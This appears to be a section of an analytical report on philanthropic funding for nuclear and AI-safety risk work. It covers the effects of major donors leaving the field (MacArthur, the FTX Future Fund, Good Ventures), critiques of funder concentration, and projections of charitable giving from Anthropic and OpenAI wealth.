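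Some people think the field needed a shock. Toma, who wanted more money for nuclear work, also argued that some funders had kept weak groups on "philanthropic life-support" for years by being their only donor but giving them too little to do much. When a main donor leaves, such groups may have to merge or close. But the loss hits groups with few other donors and small reserves, whether or not they are weak, and new groups with good ideas often have both problems.

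Foundations pay for work on nuclear risk that governments can only partly replace, including criticism of governments' own policies and unofficial talks with countries whose officials are not speaking to each other. Sceptics overlook this when they also argue that losing a third of foundation money hardly changes how neglected nuclear risk is. They point out that governments spend billions on keeping nuclear weapons and materials secure, so foundations supply only about 1% of all spending on the problem. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* recounts that many groups turned to government grants after the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations left the field in the 2000s. Those grants later shrank as well.

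### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

The largest organised replacement for MacArthur's money came four years after MacArthur announced its exit. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York and four other funders, including Longview, launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. They offered $10.2 million over two years, or $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. (Carnegie had renamed itself Andrew Carnegie Foundation by October 2026, according to its magazine, *Carnegie Reporter*.)

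Some of the consortium's money would probably have gone to nuclear work anyway. Carnegie Corporation of New York has given about $180 million to nuclear work since 1983, a little over $4 million a year. It promised the consortium up to $4 million over two years, which it could have taken from its usual nuclear budget. Without Carnegie's share, the consortium provides at most $3.1 million a year, a fifth of MacArthur's average.

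Demand far exceeded the consortium's funding. In the first call, only about one applicant in forty succeeded, and the twelve winners shared $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals in that round at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. The $68 million may overstate the need, because applicants ask for more when a new source of money appears and "promising" is a looser standard than "worth funding". But even if only a quarter of it deserved support, more than $11 million of good work went unfunded.

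The grants were smaller than the founders had expected. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported at the launch that they would probably be at least $500,000 each. When the call opened, Carnegie Corporation of New York invited requests for as little as $50,000, and only three of the twelve awards reached $500,000. The largest, $680,000, went to the Atlantic Council, and the smallest, $190,000, to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Giving smaller grants to more recipients suits a field with many small teams, but it means those teams have to write more applications.

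The consortium's money is also more restricted. MacArthur's anchor grants could pay for anything an organisation needed, but the consortium pays for projects, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) caps the contribution to general running costs at 15%. If that means 15% on top of a project's direct costs, a $400,000 grant includes about $52,000 for rent, accounts and fundraising, and the other $348,000 must go to new work. A think tank that lost $400,000 of flexible money from MacArthur could win a consortium grant of the same size and still have to lay off office staff.

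The money also did not go mainly to groups that MacArthur had supported. The Council on Strategic Risks, which had a capstone grant, won $487,000 for talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the anchor organisations, appears as a partner in another group's project. Most of the other recipients were universities and general foreign policy institutes. Anyone who wants the field to change will see this as an advantage, but it did little to help organisations that were trying to survive.

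A second call closed in May 2026, with grants of up to $1 million and decisions due at the end of the year. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation had joined by the time the call closed.

The field's total has probably fallen by more than MacArthur's exit explains. The annual totals listed on Manifold fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur was still making grants in 2021, yet that year's total is below the $32 million that Toma's figures leave for the field without MacArthur. The list dates from 2022, when some foundations had probably not yet reported their 2021 grants, so the fall looks steeper than it was.

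The only figure for 2025 is a weak forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus. Six people contributed to *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022). Their median was $17.6 million, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from $7 million to $39 million. That range is wide enough that the field could have either lost most of its money or largely recovered.

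### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away money that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made from FTX, their cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June its staff had approved 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors had chosen nearly two thirds of them. By September the total had reached about $160 million. Small donors probably give $11–24 million a year to all catastrophic-risk work, so in about seven months the fund had committed as much as they give in seven to fifteen years.

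On 10 November 2022, as customers tried to withdraw their deposits from FTX, the whole staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned. They warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

People who had been promised money lost it immediately, and some had already left jobs or hired staff because they expected it. Their losses are hard to determine because the fund's totals counted the money it had promised rather than the money it had paid.

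Groups that had already been paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's administrators to recover some payments it made in the two years before it failed, including gifts it made while it could not pay its debts. All of the fund's payments fell within that period. A group that had received $300,000 and spent $200,000 could not safely spend the remaining $100,000, and might also have to find $200,000 elsewhere.

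Some grantees faced clawbacks after FTX went bankrupt. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, agreed in 2023 to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure also had to settle. Part of the money that other donors gave in those years went to repaying FTX's creditors.

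Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but within days it paused most new grants meant to protect the long-run future while its staff worked out how much good a grant now had to do to be worth making. Good Ventures also had less to spend, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had lost about two thirds of their value since January 2022. Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people whose FTX grants had failed or were at risk of clawback. It lifted the pause in January 2023 and set a higher standard for new grants.

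The remaining donor's higher standard follows from the theory of the marginal grant. When one of two main donors disappears, its best grantees apply to the other, which funds some of them and drops the weakest projects on its own list. An organisation that moves from FTX to Open Philanthropy keeps its budget, but the field's total still falls by everything FTX would have given, unless Open Philanthropy spends more that year than it had planned. Counting how many grantees found another funder therefore understates the loss.

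Small donors and pooled funds could offer only limited emergency help. Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, offered bridging grants of under $10,000 to people who had counted on FTX's fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pointed applicants to its speculation grants. The Long-Term Future Fund had the widest remit for such applicants, but in 2023 it expected ordinary donations of about $120,000 a month, which over a year would come to less than 1% of what FTX had committed.

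A few thousand dollars can still matter a great deal to someone who has to pay rent while looking for another funder. Emergency grants are also among the least likely to displace a main donor's money, because a donor that needs two months to investigate an application cannot have planned to pay next week's bills. In the formula for a gap that lapses, x is close to 1.

FTX's collapse is the closest of the three departures to a natural experiment, because FTX failed for reasons unrelated to its grantees' work. But at the same time, falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies made other donors poorer, and the scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism, with which many of the grantees were associated. Some of the 2023 funding shortfall would have occurred even if the fund had closed in an orderly way.

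Regranting, which the Future Fund had made familiar, continued after the fund ended. Manifund took it up in 2023 with far less money.

### Good Ventures stops funding some kinds of work

In mid-2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding several smaller areas, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and the rationality community. Many early AI safety researchers came from that community, a movement around LessWrong. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants took up his time and attention and harmed his reputation, in addition to costing money. Grantees received final grants, so they had some warning.

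The sums were a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving, and its support for AI safety and biosecurity later grew several times over. But an organisation in an area it stopped funding could lose most of its income. Among organisations that serve AI safety, Lightcone Infrastructure was the most exposed. It had received $2.96 million from Open Philanthropy over two years.

Other donors made up Lightcone's loss. Its first public appeal after the announcement raised more than $2.1 million, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $1.3 million. Neither source is guaranteed from one year to the next, and within a year Lightcone was again down to its last month of money. Many of its donors were also richer than the field's usual small donors. But they could cover the sum, and thousands of users already knew what Lightcone did.

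Replacement funding for research on AI systems' possible experiences came from other foundations. In 2025 Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund (the foundation of cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb) set up the Digital Sentience Consortium, a joint programme to fund research and train people. Like the nuclear consortium, it began within about a year or two of the funding loss it was meant to address, counting the nuclear loss from the end of MacArthur's grants.

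A partial withdrawal can affect more than the groups that lose their grants. Suppose a research institute gets 90% of its money from Good Ventures for AI safety and runs a small project on AI welfare with the rest. The grant does not forbid the project, but the institute's director may still drop it in case it harms the next application. Other donors cannot see such decisions, so they cannot fill the resulting gaps. MacArthur's grantees had no reason to worry about this, because they could not apply to MacArthur again after 2023.

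Moskovitz has also returned to funding some of this work by another route. He put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, to be distributed according to the judgement of the fund's advisers, some of whom value work that his own foundation will not support. In January 2026 he gave MIRI $10 million directly. A main donor that leaves an area because of how its own grants reflect on it may still be willing to fund that area when someone else chooses the recipients.

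### Notice, size and the donors who remained

| | MacArthur | FTX Future Fund | Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | about three years | days | final grants |
| Money lost | $15–18 million a year | about $160 million committed in 2022, part of it already paid | about $1.5 million a year for Lightcone, and unpublished sums elsewhere |
| First replacement | planned, then cancelled | emergency grants within weeks | public appeal within months |
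| Main replacement | consortium, $5.1 million a year | none of similar size until AI funding grew | other foundations and individual donors |

Advance notice helped organisations plan, but it did not bring in money. Staff had time to look for other jobs, and nobody had to repay a grant, but most of MacArthur's money had not been replaced when it stopped, three years after the announcement. Notice even gives remaining donors a reason to wait, because each can hope that another will fill the gap, which is the giver's dilemma among foundations. Toma listed as an open question how existing nuclear funders would change their giving once new ones arrived, and a foundation that expected Longview's $10 million had little reason to give more itself.

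How a donor leaves also affects what others infer about its grantees. In the trials of lead gifts, a large early gift seemed to reassure other donors, and a large public exit may do the opposite. MacArthur published an evaluation that found no clear path to its nuclear goal. The evaluation covered only one ambitious strategy, but a newcomer who read just the headline might conclude that nuclear work does not succeed. FTX's collapse involved no judgement of its grantees' work, and Open Philanthropy assessed them on their merits, though with less money than before.

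The size of the lost funding seems to have mattered most. Small donors and the funds that pool their gifts could replace $1.5 million a year for one well-known organisation. MacArthur's annual grants were about as large as everything small donors probably give to catastrophic-risk work, so small donors could have replaced those grants only by dropping nearly everything else they supported. They could not have replaced the FTX Future Fund's commitments. Total funding for AI safety did recover, but mainly because Open Philanthropy expanded its giving, which left the field more dependent on one donor than it had been while FTX was giving.

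A large enough pooled reserve could have helped cover the funding gap in the nuclear case. MacArthur's money ran out at about the end of 2023, and the consortium made its first awards in January 2026. Covering two years at MacArthur's old rate would have taken about $30 million, roughly fifteen times what the Patient Philanthropy Fund held when it spent $2,000 on a report.

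## Testimony about dependence on a few donors

A funder's accounts do not show when a director drops a project to protect the next grant. Evidence of such choices has to come from people inside the field, and nearly all of them are either funded by the main donors or help to distribute their money. These witnesses therefore have something to gain or lose by what they say, and those with the most to lose may not speak.

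### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that what they call the techno-utopian approach dominates their field. It combines hope for a technologically advanced, posthuman future, a utilitarianism that adds up well-being across all lives, and the view that effects on the far future matter most. They think it leads researchers to rank speculative risks from AI above climate change, for which there is far more data, and to dismiss bans on dangerous technologies too quickly. They want a wider range of researchers, and citizens' assemblies to examine the policies researchers propose.

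Cremer and Kemp's evidence about funding takes up a footnote and a few sentences. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. More than $14 million had gone to Cremer's institute. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's institute, and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. Cremer and Kemp add that the approach seems to appeal to the main funders, and that rich donors often hold advisory posts as well as providing money.

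These facts establish that rich people with a certain outlook pay for research that shares it, but not that their money produced the outlook. In 2002 and 2003, long before Open Philanthropy existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the papers that Cremer and Kemp treat as the outlook's origin, so donors may have backed ideas they already found convincing. Concentration would still matter, because donors choose which of several outlooks get money for staff.

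One of the paper's few measurements compares citations. In May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different way of classifying catastrophic risks had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers had averaged about 39 citations a year each and the newer one about 8, so age accounts for much of the difference. The rest may reflect money, quality or Bostrom's fame.

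In the version published as a book chapter, in *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the sharper charge that the dominant approach serves the interests of elites who are themselves adding to existential risk. Those elites would include donors with a stake in AI companies.

### The fear of losing money

The claim about self-censorship comes from Cremer (2021), *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about writing the paper, rather than from the paper itself (EA stands for effective altruism). The published paper was the 28th version, and more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Cremer wrote that some reviewers tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several were senior scholars who said privately that criticising the movement's central figures would end access to funding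 from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

Funders replied in the comments. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, apologised for what the two had gone through and offered to find money for in-depth critiques. A grantmaker wrote that he would not hold the paper against its authors or their institutes in any of his decisions. Another person wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said that it also wanted to pay for criticism.

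It is easy for a funder to give a public reassurance, and each of these people could speak only for their own decisions. Cremer, however, reported warnings of a penalty but no actual penalty, and the senior scholars she described have not come forward. One commenter asked whether the threat was real or imagined. The post is good evidence that some established researchers were afraid and tried to act on that fear, but weak evidence that it was justified.

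Fear of losing a donor can change what people write even when the fear is mistaken. Suppose an institute gets its whole $2 million budget from one donor, and the director thinks there is a 2% chance that a critique would end the grant. The expected loss is $40,000, but the director worries about the 2% chance of closure. If four donors each gave $500,000 and decided independently, each with a 2% chance of leaving, the expected loss would still be $40,000, but the chance of losing all four would be about one in six million. If the four copied one another's decisions, that chance would be 2% again.

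One commenter on Cremer's post raised the same difficulty, arguing that funders who agree too closely are no better than one funder, and that funders who agree too little end up supporting work that others among them consider harmful. Another replied that even when funders think alike, someone who upsets one of them is less likely to be rejected by all of them. This seems right about personal quarrels, but the argument is weaker where funders rely on the same few advisers, as several in this field do.

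Several commenters found the paper too broad and its arguments thin. A funder may properly decline to pay for weak work, but a funder who disagrees with a conclusion will also tend to find the reasoning weak. One commenter went further, arguing that funders have a duty to limit the reach of arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others objected strongly, but a researcher reading the thread would have learned that some insiders want funders to weigh conclusions.

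Anyone who had lost a grant for speaking out would have reason to keep quiet, while people with other grievances might blame a funder unfairly. A commenter under the post stayed anonymous because, they wrote, open disagreement would probably end their chances of a job or a grant in the movement. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists gave the same reason for publishing a long critique anonymously. When a reader asked for examples of suppressed work, the group answered that a chilling effect naturally leaves few examples, which is true, but there would also be few examples if there were no chilling effect.

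Cremer ended her post by demanding that the movement break up its big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers, pay for critical work and give ordinary members some control over grants. In a later passage reproduced in *How democratic is effective altruism really*, she judged that she had persuaded nobody to carry out any of these changes, and that an essay competition for critics had changed nothing that mattered. Regranting has since let more people decide on some grants, for reasons that had little to do with her, but most of the money still came from one main donor.

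### What a patient funder offers, and what its attention costs

A single expert funder has advantages that Cremer and Kemp do not discuss. It can support a subject for ten years before much comes of it, compare grantees using information they would not publish, and spare them a dozen separate applications. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that had no full-time staff and trained five people in AI safety research. The project became MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which now takes about a hundred people at a time. Coefficient Giving repeats MATS's own figure that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. It also lists Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that evaluators now use before models are released. Coefficient Giving chose these examples to show what its money can do, so they are subject to the same selection bias as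 the pooled funds' success stories. Still, few other funders would have paid for a project like MATS in 2019.

The main funder does not insist on agreement about AI either. A leader of its AI policy team wrote in 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on basic points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. A critic replied that disagreeing about AI is safer than criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz, and guessed that such criticism would make a grant less likely. Both claims could be true because they are about different things.

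The clearest evidence that one donor's preferences affect what people study comes from the donor's own side. Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, announced the donor's partial withdrawal in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The announcement also called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

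Good Ventures said that the decision was its own, not its advisers', that working in too many areas had stretched its two leaders too thin, and that leaving an area was not a judgement on the grantees' work. The areas it left made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. Research on digital minds, which the field's own specialists thought worth exploring, waited more than a year, until October 2025, for Good Ventures to agree to consider it again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

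In the discussion that followed the 2024 announcement, Moskovitz described the demands on his attention. He wrote that every area took some of his energy, and that new areas took more as Good Ventures expanded. He was willing to bear the fear of retaliation for political work, for example, but not to let insect welfare take time from chickens and pigs. A second large donor would share such burdens as well as the funding. He recalled that when the FTX Future Fund appeared, it had felt as if more donors were on their way, but that this no longer felt true after it collapsed.

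Oliver Habryka of Lightcone told Moskovitz in the same thread that the decisions had made people at Open Philanthropy more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect" and said he had not intended it. He had no obvious reason to invent this admission, but he was relying on Habryka's impression rather than his own, and Habryka's organisation was among those losing funding.

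Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which he saw as ways to bring in other donors. A commenter asked why Open Philanthropy should pay to run a process for Tallinn, who was already rich. Habryka conceded that refusing the money was not a crazy decision, and put more weight on informal remarks by staff and people close to them, which nobody outside those conversations can check. Moskovitz wrote that he was sorry to hear it and took much of the blame for the lost time. He has since left the forum where they talked, which prompted MacAskill to praise Good Ventures in *William MacAskill's Shortform*. Moskovitz, the largest donor, will probably say less in public about these matters from now on.

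### The main funder's case for other donors

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued that the field needs more donors because Good Ventures will not support some good projects, such as those of conservative groups working on AI policy. The day before publication, Good Ventures had agreed to consider more work of that kind, which weakened the example.

Policy groups also need funders who suit their politics and their country. Malaria nets work equally well whoever buys them, but a right-of-centre think tank gains credibility from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European donors. This is a reason to prefer several separate donors over one pooled fund, and the essay understates how much it favours small donors. A few hundred citizens giving to a group in their own country are about as suitable a source of funding as it could have.

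Lack of money may not be holding conservative groups back. The leader of the AI policy team wrote in 2024 that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre work but that his team had found few projects good enough to fund. A critic answered that the team did not know the people who could run good projects. If the critic was right, a conservative donor's contacts would be more useful than the donor's money.

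The essay's most persuasive argument is its admission that Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and was now catching up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had meanwhile been making grants on its own judgement. It gave about $15 million in 2025, less than 4% of Coefficient Giving's total, so an independent funder can be useful without being nearly as large. Its donors were not small, however. They helped to correct an error of judgement that a fund following Open Philanthropy's advice would have repeated.

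### Two to five times as good as what?

Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that they can typically point outside donors to grants they believe are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The comparison is only with that marginal funding, not with Good Ventures' average grant or with what the same donor would have achieved alone.

Better grants can remain open to outside donors because Good Ventures won't make them or because the organisation limits its main donor's share of the budget. If that limit is a share c, each outside dollar allows the main donor to give up to c/(1 − c) dollars more. This implicit match is 50 cents when the limit is a third and a dollar when it is a half.

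A hypothetical policy group could use $2 million, has raised $800,000 from other donors and will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. It can therefore take $800,000 from Good Ventures, which leaves it $400,000 short. Two hundred people giving $1,000 each would close the gap, because their $200,000 would let the group accept another $200,000 from Good Ventures.

As with other matches, the calculation has to subtract the marginal grant that Good Ventures gives up. If a dollar of that grant does 1 unit of good and a dollar at the chosen organisation does v units, an outside dollar that brings a second dollar from Good Ventures does a net 2v − 1 units.

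| Good done per dollar at the organisation | Outside dollar, no response from Good Ventures | Outside dollar that brings one more from Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

The implicit match adds nothing if the organisation is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant. With a match, the organisation has to be one and a half to three times as good as that grant to reach the claimed range, and without one, two to five times as good. If the staff counted both dollars without subtracting what Good Ventures' dollar would have achieved elsewhere, an organisation at the margin would wrongly appear as "2x". They gave the range as a belief and showed no calculation, in an essay meant to attract donors.

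The range also covers only grants that the staff know about and like, so it leaves out any they have overlooked. Someone who wants to correct the main funder's blind spots has to look for grants without its help, which puts the advice in tension with the argument about blind spots. In 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Their gifts add money to the field but may not add new judgement about how to spend it. Coefficient Giving's staff reply that these donors turn down most of the recommendations they receive.

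Coefficient Giving offers a list of recommended grants to people who give at least $250,000 a year, about 365 times the median gift in the Effective Altruism Survey. Someone with $1,000 to give does not get the list. They can still look for groups that have reached such a limit, but an outside donation does not bring in further funding at a group that gets nearly all its gifts from Coefficient Giving, as Epoch AI does.

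### Money, or people to give it away

By 2026 staff at Coefficient Giving were describing a different shortage, of grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, recruiting for its AI teams that spring, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move over $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A former colleague, who had just left for the Astralis Foundation, guessed that between 30 and 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. He had seen good proposals refused or delayed because nobody had time to examine them. If the main funders give the $1.85 billion they expect to in 2026, that would average $31–62 million per full-time grant investigator.

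Both men were encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and the count of 30 to 60 took twenty minutes. Coefficient Giving's actions are better evidence. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend their time designing new projects and finding people to run them. Its giving still grew quickly that year, much of it through a few very large grants. This is consistent with a shortage of staff, because a $100 million grant does not take a thousand times as long to investigate as a $100,000 one.

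Someone who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this account. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that the fund hires people for a month or two and they allocate millions of dollars sensibly enough, so either the work is easy and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it is hard and the fund is doing harm. Muehlhauser replied with reasons a good group may still be short of money, and these have different consequences for a small gift.

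| Why the group is short | What a $1,000 gift does |
|---|---|
| It wants more of its money from other funders | Adds up to about $2,000, if the group accepts at most half from Good Ventures, has reached that limit and Good Ventures will pay |
| It could use more, but for work below Coefficient Giving's bar | Adds $1,000, for work that Coefficient Giving values less than its own weakest grants |
| Its needs have grown since its last grant, or its renewal is waiting in a queue | Adds $1,000 now, some of which a later grant may offset |

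None of these gifts is simply absorbed into the main funder's budget. A dollar given to a funder that already has more money than its staff can spend would be, at least for a year. If staff time is the constraint, small donors should give directly to groups or to funds whose staff have time to read applications.

The shortage of grantmakers' time affects small projects most. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in a working year of 1,800 hours moves about $17,000 an hour, so a $25,000 grant justifies roughly an hour and a half of work. A donor who already knows a researcher's work can decide in less time. Such donors contribute both money and an assessment that nobody at a large funder had time to make, so the argument supports giving by informed donors much more than giving by those who choose the best-known name.

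The argument does not apply to nuclear risk, where the consortium received far more promising proposals in its first call than its members could fund.

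## Projections: what wealth from AI companies may do

Grantmakers who already lack time to examine proposals may soon have far more money to give away. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its co-founders and many of its staff have promised shares to charity, and a foundation owns about a quarter of its rival OpenAI. Nearly all of this wealth is still in shares of the two companies, and most of the promises don't specify an amount for catastrophic risks.

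### What the companies and their staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by the broadcaster KSL. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The pledge nearly tripled in value although no founder had promised a larger share. The shares then fell to about $73 within ten days of the listing, as onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) reported, which reduced the pledge's value by about $13 billion. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out.

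Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The only use of the fund that Anthropic has described in any detail is help for workers whose jobs AI affects.

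Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early staff got three dollars for every dollar they gave and that, according to the company, about half of its employees take part. This match adds more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, because Anthropic's shares would otherwise mostly have stayed with its investors.

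The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion that year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Part of this is for what it calls AI resilience, which its website says includes detecting and preventing biological threats, independent tests of AI models and basic safety research, as well as the effects of AI on children. Other early grants were unrelated to catastrophic risks. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

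### The forecast of $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May, Ransohoff (2026) added up three pools of money in *The third wave of American philanthropy* and assumed that their owners would want to spend a tenth of the total each year. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation at Anthropic's listing price and adds the fund the company announced in October.

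| Pool | Ransohoff's figure, May 2026 | At the listing price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | $75 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $507 billion |
| A tenth of the total | $37 billion | $51 billion |

The employees' pool is the least certain. Ransohoff started from an estimate of $20–40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, and scaled it up. The founders' pool rose less than the company's value because Ransohoff assumed the founders owned 13%, whereas the $112 billion figure implies about 9%.

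Ransohoff also gives a higher figure, about $100 billion a year, for a case in which both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year if both companies list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His figure agrees with Ransohoff's lower one, but this is weak support because both multiply much the same holdings by much the same rate. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* finds an annual spending rate of about 10% plausible but warns that a single figure of $40 billion does not show the much wider range of possible outcomes.

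Projected giving depends as much on the payout rate as on share prices. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, applies this rate to the same three pools and gets about $17 billion a year.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the only pool with a published spending plan, and the planned rate is far below either rate. The $1 billion planned for 2026 is less than half a percent of the stake at Ransohoff's valuation, about a twentieth of the rate she assumes. At that rate, the foundation would add $1 billion to the annual flow instead of $22 billion. However, it is growing quickly from a small base, so its spending in its first full year may be a poor guide to its spending in its fifth.

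### Why the grants may come slowly

Most of Anthropic's staff cannot yet sell or give away the bulk of their shares. They could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the date, price and number of shares for a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, is due by about mid-May 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

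Many people may wait to give even once they are able to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, although he thinks a sense of peril may lead AI donors to act more urgently. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a company that manages charitable accounts for Anthropic's staff, expects AI donors to give faster than earlier generations did. He sees the staff's giving first-hand, but he also profits from it.

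Donors also need people to find and check grants. The earlier guess of 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grant investigators implied an average of $31–62 million in grants per investigator in 2026. With the same number of investigators, the average would be $58–117 million if the field's funders gave $3.5 billion a year, and $150–300 million if they gave $9 billion. At $9 billion, donors would have to train many more grantmakers, make much larger grants or leave money unspent.

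*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) forecasts funding by subtracting the shares that can't be sold, the money that donors hold on to, and donations to other causes, which take most of the rest. The result varies widely even among assumptions that aren't absurd. If donors can sell half of the $370 billion, spend 5% of that each year and give 5% of the spending to catastrophic risks, the field gets about $460 million a year. If they can sell everything, spend 10% a year and give a fifth of the spending to the field, it gets $7.4 billion a year, sixteen times as much.

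### What the flow would do to the shares

The next table shows what would happen if 1%, 5% or 20% of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year went to catastrophic-risk work. It starts from the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, plus $24 million from small donors, the top of the earlier range. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million moves from the starting total to the new money so that it isn't counted twice. The table assumes that everyone else gives the same amount as before, and one column assumes that half of the new money follows Coefficient Giving's advice.

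| Share of the flow | New money a year | Field's total | Coefficient's share | Coefficient's share, with money that follows its advice | Small donors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 as expected | – | $1.88 billion | 53% | – | 1.3% |
| 1% | $0.37 billion | $2.00 billion | 50% | 59% | 1.2% |
| 5% | $1.85 billion | $3.48 billion | 29% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 20% | $7.4 billion | $9.03 billion | 11% | 52% | 0.3% |

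At 1%, almost nothing would change, because the OpenAI Foundation may already supply two thirds of that money. At 5%, Coefficient Giving would no longer provide most of the field's funding. At 20%, it would be one large funder among several, and small donors would have to give nearly five times as much, about $117 million a year, to keep the share they have now.

A figure of 20% assumes that AI wealth goes to catastrophic risks at nearly the same rate as the effective giving movement's money, about 30% of which went there in 2025. Some of Anthropic's staff belong to that movement, and more than 60 current and former employees have taken Giving What We Can's pledge, according to Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times. But the pledge does not commit them to a particular cause, and other charities are seeking the money too. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has published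 proposals to spend it on vaccines and maternal and newborn health, including those in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). The US treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will soon give to a government savings scheme for children.

### Thousands of employees, a few advisers

If about half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees use the match, roughly 2,650 people would give separately. Few of them would be small donors. Ransohoff's figure of $60 billion, divided equally among them, comes to about $23 million each. The true distribution is very uneven, and former employees hold part of the money, but many of these donors could each fund a small institute alone.

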